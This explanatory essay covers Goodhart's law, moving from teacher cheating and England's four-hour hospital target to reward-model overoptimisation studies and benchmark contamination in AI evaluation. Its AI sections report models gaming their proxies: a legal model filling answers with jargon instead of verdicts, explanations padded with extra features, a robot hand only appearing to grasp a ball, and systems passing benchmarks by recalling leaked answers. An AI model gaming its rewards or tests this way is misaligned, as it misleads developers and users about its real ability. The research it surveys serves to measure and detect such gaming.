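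They treat this as a minimum. When they tested their method by altering real answer sheets, it detected only 4% of cases in which three consecutive answers were changed for a quarter of a class. With six answers changed for half the class, it detected a little over half. It wrongly labelled a simulated excellent teacher a cheat about 2% of the time. They also left out a practice that seems to have been common, in which nearly every pupil in a class ends the test with a long run of the same letter, presumably because someone filled in the blanks.

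In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt test the method by giving 117 classes a second test a few weeks after the first, with the system's own staff in charge of the papers (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). The researchers chose the classes by their answers and their gains so far, because the next year's scores did not exist yet. The table gives average gains since the previous spring, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

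| Type of class | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

Pupils' lack of reason to try hard on the retest can't explain the falls, because classes with ordinary answers kept nearly all their gains. Randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points. Luck is a more serious rival explanation in reading, where the most suspicious classes had started with larger gains than the honest-looking ones. In maths the two groups had started with almost equal gains, yet the suspicious classes lost 10.7 points and the honest-looking ones lost 3.3. The suspicious classes still kept a maths gain slightly above the city average of 16.9, so some of their improvement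 was probably real.

The school system used the results to open investigations into 29 classrooms. In the retests, getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong predicted a fall in scores much better than the other three signs did.

In Chicago, unlike in New York, pressure from officials seems to have mattered. From 1996, the city threatened schools with closure if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and made some pupils repeat a year if they failed. Cheating then rose in low-achieving classes, which were most at risk under the new rules, but did not change noticeably in high-achieving ones.

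### Distortion that leaves no trace

If every marker in New York had added three points to every paper, the whole distribution would have moved up three points and stayed smooth, so comparing it with a fitted curve would not have revealed the inflation. Dee and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If teachers also marked generously away from the pass marks, the 44% measures only the extra generosity near them.

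Many proxies have no threshold. A private Medicare insurer gains from almost any serious condition it adds, whatever the patient's previous score, so there is no point where scores should cluster. The Chicago method also misses score inflation from teaching to the test, because pupils drilled on the test's predictable features write their own answers and may keep their gains as long as the test stays the same. A smooth distribution with unremarkable answers is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is sound.

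### England's four-hour target

Bunching can also make a useful change in behaviour look like cheating. From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a requirement lowered to 95% in late 2010. Managers who kept missing the target risked their jobs. In 2011–12, a hospital that fell short in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average patient. The distribution of waiting times has a tall spike just before four hours.

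Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence of how hospitals met the four-hour target for emergency departments. Some brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. To meet a related limit on how long patients could wait on a trolley for a bed, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had.

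Their article also reports that the share of patients staying longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. Auditors found signs that patients were more satisfied, but Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine. A hospital that reports meeting its target may be doing well in every respect, neglecting work that nobody measures, meeting the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or falsifying its records.

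In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the spike to estimate that the target shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes and lowered their mortality by 14%.

The researchers could not directly compare waits with and without the target, because they had no national waiting times from before it and it applied to every English hospital. Instead, they took 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, set aside waits between 180 and 400 minutes, and fitted a curve to the rest to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. Patients who would have stayed more than four hours, but left within four because of the target, left 59 minutes sooner on average.

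Comparing death rates on either side of the mark would not have been enough, because the target also changed which patients left before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that without a target 2% of patients who leave shortly before four hours die within a month, and 4% of those who leave later. The target then moves some of the later patients forward, until they make up a quarter of the earlier group. Even if faster care helped nobody, that group's death rate would rise to

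$$0.75 \times 2\% + 0.25 \times 4\% = 2.5\%.$$

If the actual rate is 2.15%, the target has lowered deaths to 14% below the number expected for the new mix of patients.

This calculation assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed longer. If staff had picked the healthier ones, those patients' good health would be mistaken for an effect of the target. Gruber and colleagues checked for this by running the same calculation on patients' age, which no target can change, and found no significant effect. Results were similar for other personal characteristics, though staff may still have chosen patients by signs of illness that were not recorded.

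False records cannot account for much of the spike in these years. A clerk who wrote 239 minutes for every late patient would produce too many times ending in nine. The researchers used the pattern of final digits to estimate that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1% of times. Careful falsification could escape that check, but it would not lower mortality. A similar-looking spike at the ambulance services' eight-minute target had a different cause, since an inquiry cited by Bevan and Hood found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to below eight minutes.

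The target did distort medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, and many of the extra admissions involved so little treatment that their main purpose seems to have been to end the measured wait. The extra admissions raised government spending on inpatient care by roughly 5%. Deaths fell most among the patient groups whose waits fell most, and did not fall further where admissions rose more. In a column for VoxEU, the researchers say this strongly suggests, but does not prove, that shorter waits saved lives.

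The 14% refers to deaths within 30 days. After a year the reduction was about 3%, because some of the patients saved by faster care had died by then, as had more of the other patients. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the one-year death rate among affected patients fell from 9% to 8.7%, which would mean about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. An emergency-medicine briefing on PoliticsHome cites several Australian studies that also link time targets to lower mortality.

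In New York, the number of papers above the curve measured distortion, because changing a mark does not change what a pupil knows. In England, the size of the spike in departures is a poor measure of distortion, because a patient who leaves after 235 minutes instead of 290 really has had a shorter wait.

Some possible harms fall outside the estimate. The clock started when a patient entered the department, so time in an ambulance outside did not count, and people whose operations a hospital cancelled may never have appeared in the emergency records. Such harm can be serious. At one hospital with a separate target for new eye appointments, staff met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The study also estimates only the short-run effect of the deadline, with staffing and computer systems unchanged. For patients who reached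 the emergency department, the evidence favours the target despite the gaming. Nobody has added up the harm to everyone else, and it can't be calculated from a list of the ways hospitals gamed the target.

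## Tracking true quality as an AI system is optimised

Gruber and colleagues could study England's four-hour target only at the level of pressure that officials had chosen. With an AI system, researchers can increase optimisation pressure in small steps and, in an artificial setting, measure the quantity the proxy stands for at each step. They can plot the distortion as a curve and look for the point where further optimisation starts to do harm.

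The usual proxy in this work is a reward model. Chatbot developers want answers that people prefer, but training produces far too many answers for people to judge. So they pay people to compare some pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot to raise the reward model's score. Researchers had often seen chatbots get worse when this optimisation went too far. Measuring the effect was expensive because the differences were small and each level of optimisation needed many human judgements.

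Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the people with a large reward model, whose score, the gold reward, counts as the truth within the experiment. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for checking. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, recording both scores along the way but never using the gold reward to guide the optimisation. They set both scores to zero for the starting system and rescaled the proxies to match the gold model's preferences, so it is reasonable to subtract one score from the other.

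### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n sampling. The system writes $n$ answers to the same question, the proxy scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means more optimisation pressure.

Reinforcement learning changes the system itself, so it has no $n$. To describe both methods, researchers use KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised system's answers have moved from those of the starting system:

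$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting system gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimisation. The divergence is zero if the two systems behave identically. If the optimised system gives only answers from the best 1% of the starting system's output, each of these is 100 times as likely as before, and the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

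For best-of-n, the divergence follows from the ranks of the answers. Rank every possible answer by its proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank $u$, while the best of $n$ has rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$. The average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over the winners is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and for the winners $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$. So

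$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing the best of 4 answers gives a divergence of $1.39 - 0.75$, or about 0.64 nats, and choosing the best of 600 gives about 5.4 nats. The divergence grows so slowly with n that best-of-n suits only light optimisation. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, in settings such as summarising text, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to each question to reach that divergence.

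The formula assumes that the system rarely writes the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula otherwise gives only an upper limit. For example, if a system can answer only yes or no, with equal probability, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, but the formula gives 5.4 for $n = 600$. The error is small for long answers, which rarely repeat exactly.

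### Gold reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

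Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$. The peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gold reward there is $\beta$ times that distance. (The second formula fails very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.)

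The table uses invented coefficients for best-of-n, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and a proxy score of $1.25d$. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rose roughly linearly with $d$.

| Answers per question | Divergence (nats) | Proxy score | Gold reward | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 600 | 5.4 | 2.90 | 0.97 | 1.93 |
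| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.95 | 0.66 | 3.29 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

Distortion is already present at four answers, long before quality falls. Here it equals $0.25d + 0.25d^2$. Gao and colleagues attribute the $d$ term to what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of the $d^2$ term to extremal Goodhart, because normally distributed noise alone cannot make gold reward fall. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving answers.

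Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they later ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. This successful prediction is the best evidence for the formula, because many curves would fit a rise and a fall. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so their results are more useful for predicting true quality than for predicting the size of the distortion.

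Quality peaked later and higher with larger proxies, because $\beta$ fell smoothly as proxy size increased while, for reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance whatever their size. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of the system under optimisation, language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same.

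Divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, partly because a system can change in ways that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Developers often penalise divergence to try to prevent over-optimisation, but in this experiment the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve quality at a given divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the penalty can fail altogether when errors are heavy-tailed.

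Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the proxy. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, splitting the training into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold reward. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 in a single round of reinforcement learning, and four rounds covering the same total distance would reach 3.24. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

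Later work found similar curves with other kinds of proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a checklist for marking medical answers. Gold scores on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

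### How much quality a set of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the divergence budget, meaning the most divergence that the developers allow, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

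$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

A simple model explains the square root in Gao and colleagues' formulas. Suppose the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ draws is then about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average when $N$ is large. A system whose divergence is limited to $K$ can do about as well as the best of $e^K$ draws, which gives a gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

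But the chooser cannot see the draws and knows only the results of $M$ comparisons. These involve at most $2M$ answers, and any other answer is just a random draw. Even a perfect ranking of the $2M$ answers would therefore give no more than the best of $2M$ draws. Only some of them will suit a new question. If that share is $p$, Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

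and that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is about 8.7, so allowing more than 8.7 nats of divergence does not raise the limit. More data raises it very slowly. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by less than 3%.

This limit is a plateau, not a decline. In the proof, the ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimising harder against that proxy can stop helping but cannot lower expected quality, because the expected gold reward of the chosen answers always equals their expected proxy score. Quality declines only if the proxy's errors lead optimisation towards worse answers. Some faulty proxies cause neither a plateau nor a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n keeps improving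 quality if the proxy overstates every answer by the same amount. The proxy score may keep rising both on a plateau and past a peak, but further optimisation wastes computing time in the first case and makes the developer's product worse in the second.

To test the rule for data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A small chatbot wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the gold model compared them in 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then had each proxy choose among $n$ answers to each of 128 new questions, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward its choices earned at any $n$.

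A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak across proxies trained on different amounts of data. Adding noise that reversed about a third of the labels lowered this to around 95% or 96%. The line fitted far better than one in $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, which explained 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest proxy without noise. But for that proxy a line in $\log M$ did nearly as well, at 99.0% against 99.2%, and slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger proxies without noise, a statistical test favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the returns to more data shrink quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

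Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding questions, 300 comparisons at a time, so the smallest dataset covered only two questions. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a wider range of questions rather than from more comparisons. They also recorded only the peak for each proxy, so the fit does not show how steeply quality falls after the peak.

### Accurate judges that train worse systems

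A developer choosing between reward models would normally check which one agrees more often with the gold judgements on a fixed set of examples. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that this check can favour the wrong model.

A generative reward model outputs its judgement as text. Raychev and colleagues compared models that output only which of two stories is better with models that write out their reasoning first. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on readers' votes on stories posted to Reddit. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning models agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only models did at every size. The researchers then trained story-writing systems with each reward model and used the gold model to compare their stories. In seven of eight matched pairs, the system trained with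 the answer-only model reached the higher peak by this measure.

Systems trained by the reasoning models also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60. On the usual Elo scale, which is used in chess, a system 130 points ahead would win about 68% of comparisons, and one 60 points ahead about 59%. In a separate test, Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning model at several stages of its training. The version that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained a better writer than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

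As with Baker's performance measures, agreement before optimisation did not guarantee usefulness during it. A judge may be very accurate on stories written by people but poor on those written by a system that has started to exploit it. The study can't establish that written reasoning is the cause, since the two kinds of reward model were also trained differently. The margin of error on the difference in peaks excluded zero in only five of the eight pairs.

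### Running indicators in a legal-reasoning experiment

When developers have some measure of true quality, they can monitor distortion during training without fitting a curve. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tried two running indicators on a model that answered yes-or-no legal questions. They deliberately chose a bad proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. They also recorded a true reward of 1 for a right answer, $-1$ for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, but did not use it in training.

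The rolling correlation is the ordinary correlation between proxy and true reward, calculated over a moving window of recent answers. It should be close to 1 while the proxy is a good guide, and near or below zero once the two have come apart. The other indicator is the regret gap:

$$RG_t = (P_t - P_0) - \alpha(T_t - T_0),$$

where $P_t$ and $T_t$ are smoothed averages of the proxy and the true reward at time $t$. This is the formula for distortion with an exchange rate, $\alpha$, between the two scales. Sahoo and Shenk estimated $\alpha$ from the first tenth of training, as the rise in the proxy that went with a one-point rise in true reward. If $\alpha$ is 2, and the proxy later rises by 3 while true reward rises by 1, the regret gap is 1.

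At the end of training the correlation was $-0.020$ and the regret gap was 1.097. Accuracy on 320 test questions had fallen from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%, because most responses no longer reached a verdict. The model was instructed to give its verdict at the end, but the program cut off every response at 256 tokens (word fragments), and the model had learned to fill that space with legal prose. The share of responses with a verdict fell from 90% to 10.9%. Of the roughly 35 verdicts that remained, 65.7% were right, compared with 55.6% before training, but 35 is too few to conclude that the model had kept its legal ability.

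Both indicators pointed in the right direction, but they are hard to interpret. Average true reward, calculated from the test results, fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03 during the collapse, because a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0 on average, and so does a model that never answers. The correlation stayed near zero throughout training, so it did not show when training went wrong, and it would tend to be weak anyway once nearly every response earned a true reward of 0.

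The exchange rate is doubtful too. It depends on the proxy and true quality rising together early in training, but on a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476 while the proxy rose. A developer with a less obviously bad proxy might get a better estimate.

Sahoo and Shenk also built a warning score to flag responses that merely looked lawyerly. They based it on citations, jargon and length, the same features that the proxy rewarded. Training drove the score close to its maximum for almost every response, so it no longer distinguished right responses from wrong ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must not depend on the features that the proxy rewards. Their study used one model and one training run.

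### A theoretical argument for decline

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a capable enough optimiser of a simple proxy will do worse than a system with random settings. A robot with random settings falls over, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it, and most rearrangements would be terrible for people.

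In their model, a designer writes the proxy before knowing which outcomes the system will be able to bring about. The system then finds the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. Most outcomes are unattainable, so it isn't enough for the designer to put one good outcome at the top. The proxy needs a long list of good outcomes, in case the system can't reach the first ones. Marklund and colleagues prove that to keep the average true reward above a safety threshold $v$, the proxy must contain at least

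$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $p$ is the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable system could bring it about. The quantity $q$ is the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation. The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify a good outcome, and $1/p$ is roughly the length of the list.

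Suppose $v = 0.5$, $q = 0.001$ and $p$ is one in a million. The bracket is about 4, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so Aouad and colleagues' 300,000 comparisons would provide less than a tenth of that. If $p$ were one in a hundred, the minimum would be only 400 bits. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is impractically large, but nobody has measured $p$ or $q$ for an actual system.

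The theorem also assumes that outcomes' true rewards are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of a similar one. Reward models, however, are useful because similar answers tend to have similar quality. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but this helps only if a system can reach some groups much more easily than any single outcome. Both versions assume that the true reward is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable, and that the designer never revises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual revision as one way to reduce the risk.

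Aouad and colleagues also assume independent rewards, but in their result true quality levels off as optimisation increases. This is because an unfamiliar answer in their game is on average as good as the starting system's usual answer, so optimising a worthless proxy does no harm. Marklund and colleagues instead assume that pursuing an arbitrary goal usually leads to a much worse outcome than doing nothing. That may be true of a powerful system acting in the world, but it is less obviously true of a chatbot choosing among its own answers.

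Limited optimisation can still help in their model. They prove that, under a mild condition, even very little information is enough for some proxy to improve on the uninformed starting point, provided that the system stays close enough to that point. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, agrees with the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves, but it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists.

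### The gold reward is itself a model

The main weakness of the gold-reward experiments is that they use another model's scores as the measure of true quality. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident answers, optimisation will produce more of them, both scores will rise, and the curve will show no distortion. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want, and that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to apply to human judges.

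The story-writing study shows why a gold model's ratings may not track true quality. Raychev and colleagues had a different model re-judge 80 pairs of stories by systems at their peaks. In 42 pairs, it preferred the story from the system trained by an answer-only judge. This near-even split does not confirm the gold model's ranking. In one setting, 94% of the stories by such a system began with the same line. The gold model still rated that system highly because it compared only two stories at a time and could not detect that the system's stories were nearly all alike.

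The decline also appears when researchers can calculate true quality, so imperfect gold models are not its only cause. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to name the features behind a decision, and a program could score its explanation exactly. Training on this exact score raised its average from 0.731 to 0.871. Training on a weaker check, which an explanation could pass by naming more features than necessary, lowered the true score to 0.667 while the proxy reached 0.940. One explanation named eight features where three were enough.

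Only tasks with checkable answers can be scored exactly. For other tasks, replacing the gold model with people would not make the scores exact, because people can be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people watched a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The robot learned to look as though it had grasped the ball.

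## Testing AI systems on tasks they could not prepare for

Developers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. A benchmark score is a proxy for how well a system would do on other tasks of the same kind. The score can overstate that ability for several reasons, even when a program can check every answer exactly.

A benchmark's questions and answers may leak into a system's training data, which researchers call contamination. Much of that data comes from the internet, where many benchmarks are public, so a system may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Developers also try many versions of a system and keep the one that scores best. Suppose 20 versions would each get 80% of all possible questions right, and the benchmark has 1,000 questions. If each version's luck is independent, the best will score about 82.4%, and the extra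 2.4 points will disappear on a new test. A system may also pass automated marking without doing the task, for instance by writing software that passes the tests but doesn't do what its users need.

### Building the same test again

Leaked answers and lucky versions raise the score only on the particular questions in the benchmark. Researchers can therefore write new questions to the old recipe and measure how far scores drop. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that systems must sort into categories. They divided the drop into three parts, which in terms of accuracy are

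$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{old}} - A) + (A - A') + (A' - A_{\text{new}}).$$

Here $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are a system's accuracy on the two tests, $A$ is its accuracy on all the photographs that the original recipe could have produced, and $A'$ is its accuracy on all those that the new recipe could have produced. The bracketed terms represent inflation, a difference in difficulty, and chance.

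Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test, now known as ImageNetV2. The test had 10,000 photographs, so chance could explain only about one point of the drop. Researchers had been tuning systems on ImageNet for almost ten years, so inflated scores on the original test seemed the obvious explanation.

But the ranking of the systems hardly changed. One of the best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older system, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Across all systems, accuracy on the new test was close to $1.11 \times A_{\text{old}} - 20.2$, where $A_{\text{old}}$ is the percentage accuracy on the old test, so a lead of 10 points on the old test became a lead of about 11 on the new one. If years of tuning had inflated the later systems' scores more than the earlier ones', their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were harder,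 though they could not rule out that every system's score had been inflated by the same amount.

Small choices in how the new photographs were selected had a large effect on scores. The selection relied on online workers, who said whether each photograph showed the right category. Systems scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test when nearly all workers agreed about the new photographs, but 11.8 points lower when the new photographs were chosen to match the original level of agreement.

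Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that this matching was itself biased. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so the measured agreement rates were noisy. The new photographs came from a pool with generally lower agreement, so the measured rates of those that seemed to match were, on average, higher than their true rates. After measuring agreement again and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the 11.7-point drop to a difference between the tests rather than a failure of the systems. About 3.6 points remained unexplained.

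### New arithmetic problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the method to GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private.

They also checked that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets, although such weak models solve too few problems for this to be a sensitive check.

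Some systems' accuracy fell by up to 8 points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading systems of the time did about equally well on both sets. If the new problems were simply harder, the leading systems' scores would probably have fallen too, so this pattern suggests that some scores were inflated. The consistency within families matters because chance can move a single score of 80% on 1,205 problems by about 2.3 points either way.

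Systems with larger drops also tended to give a higher probability to the exact wording of GSM8k, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. The relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cautions that the comparison does not rule out every explanation other than contamination.

The small model Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop does not mean that a system has no ability. A steady score, in turn, does not prove that the training data were clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, but Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that its developer had removed leaked problems for that model alone. They suspect that it had become good enough to solve new problems whether or not it had seen the old ones.

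### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a system can repair software. Its problems are real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The system gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its work. The projects' own programmers wrote most of these tests. The system succeeds only if its code passes every test. Some of the tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

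In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether limitations of the systems or flaws in the benchmark explained the remaining failures.

It audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 59.4% were seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not ask for. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at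 once, and the tests covered all three although the problem described only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the sample OpenAI chose, which was limited to problems that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no fair solution could pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, only slightly above the 80.9% record. The slowdown may therefore have reflected the limits of the tests.

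Leakage, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which raised the suspicion that it had seen the answers in training. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with questions about the benchmark. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's text for some problems.

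A simple sum shows how the two faults combine:

$$\text{score} = C - F + L.$$

$C$ is the number of tasks the system can do, $F$ is the number of its correct solutions that the tests reject, and $L$ is the number of passes it gets only because answers leaked. Suppose that a system can do 80 tasks out of 100, that the tests reject 15 of its solutions, and that leaked answers earn it 10 extra passes. It scores 75, which is only 5 below the true figure even though 25 of the 100 results are wrong. If its successor can do the same 80 tasks but gets 10 more passes from leaked answers, the score rises to 85.

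Leaks and flawed tests also interact, because a system that has memorised the original fix may know a function name that a test requires but the task doesn't state. OpenAI found evidence that such exposure helped systems pass underspecified tests. Removing the leaks without repairing the tests could therefore push scores further below real ability.

The investigation showed that leakage had happened but did not estimate $L$. Even if a system reproduces a repair when questioned, that doesn't prove it relied on the repair during the test. A search that finds no leakage proves even less. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that matching text misses rephrased questions, and that outsiders cannot search the training data of many commercial systems.

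### The recommended replacement

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, because no system had reproduced a complete repair from it word for word. Within months the company withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Several audits have produced very different counts of the faults.

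The lowest count comes from *One to More, More to One* (2026), which excluded a task only if someone had published evidence about that task. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes a forum contributor who counted tasks that no system could fairly solve. The highest count comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which set out to repair the benchmark.

| Audit | What it counted | Share of the 731 tasks |
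|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* | Tasks excluded on published evidence | 15% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | Unsolvable tasks | 15–24% |
| OpenAI, AI agents with a researcher's final judgement | Broken tasks | 27% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Broken tasks | 34% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed for any reason | 66% |

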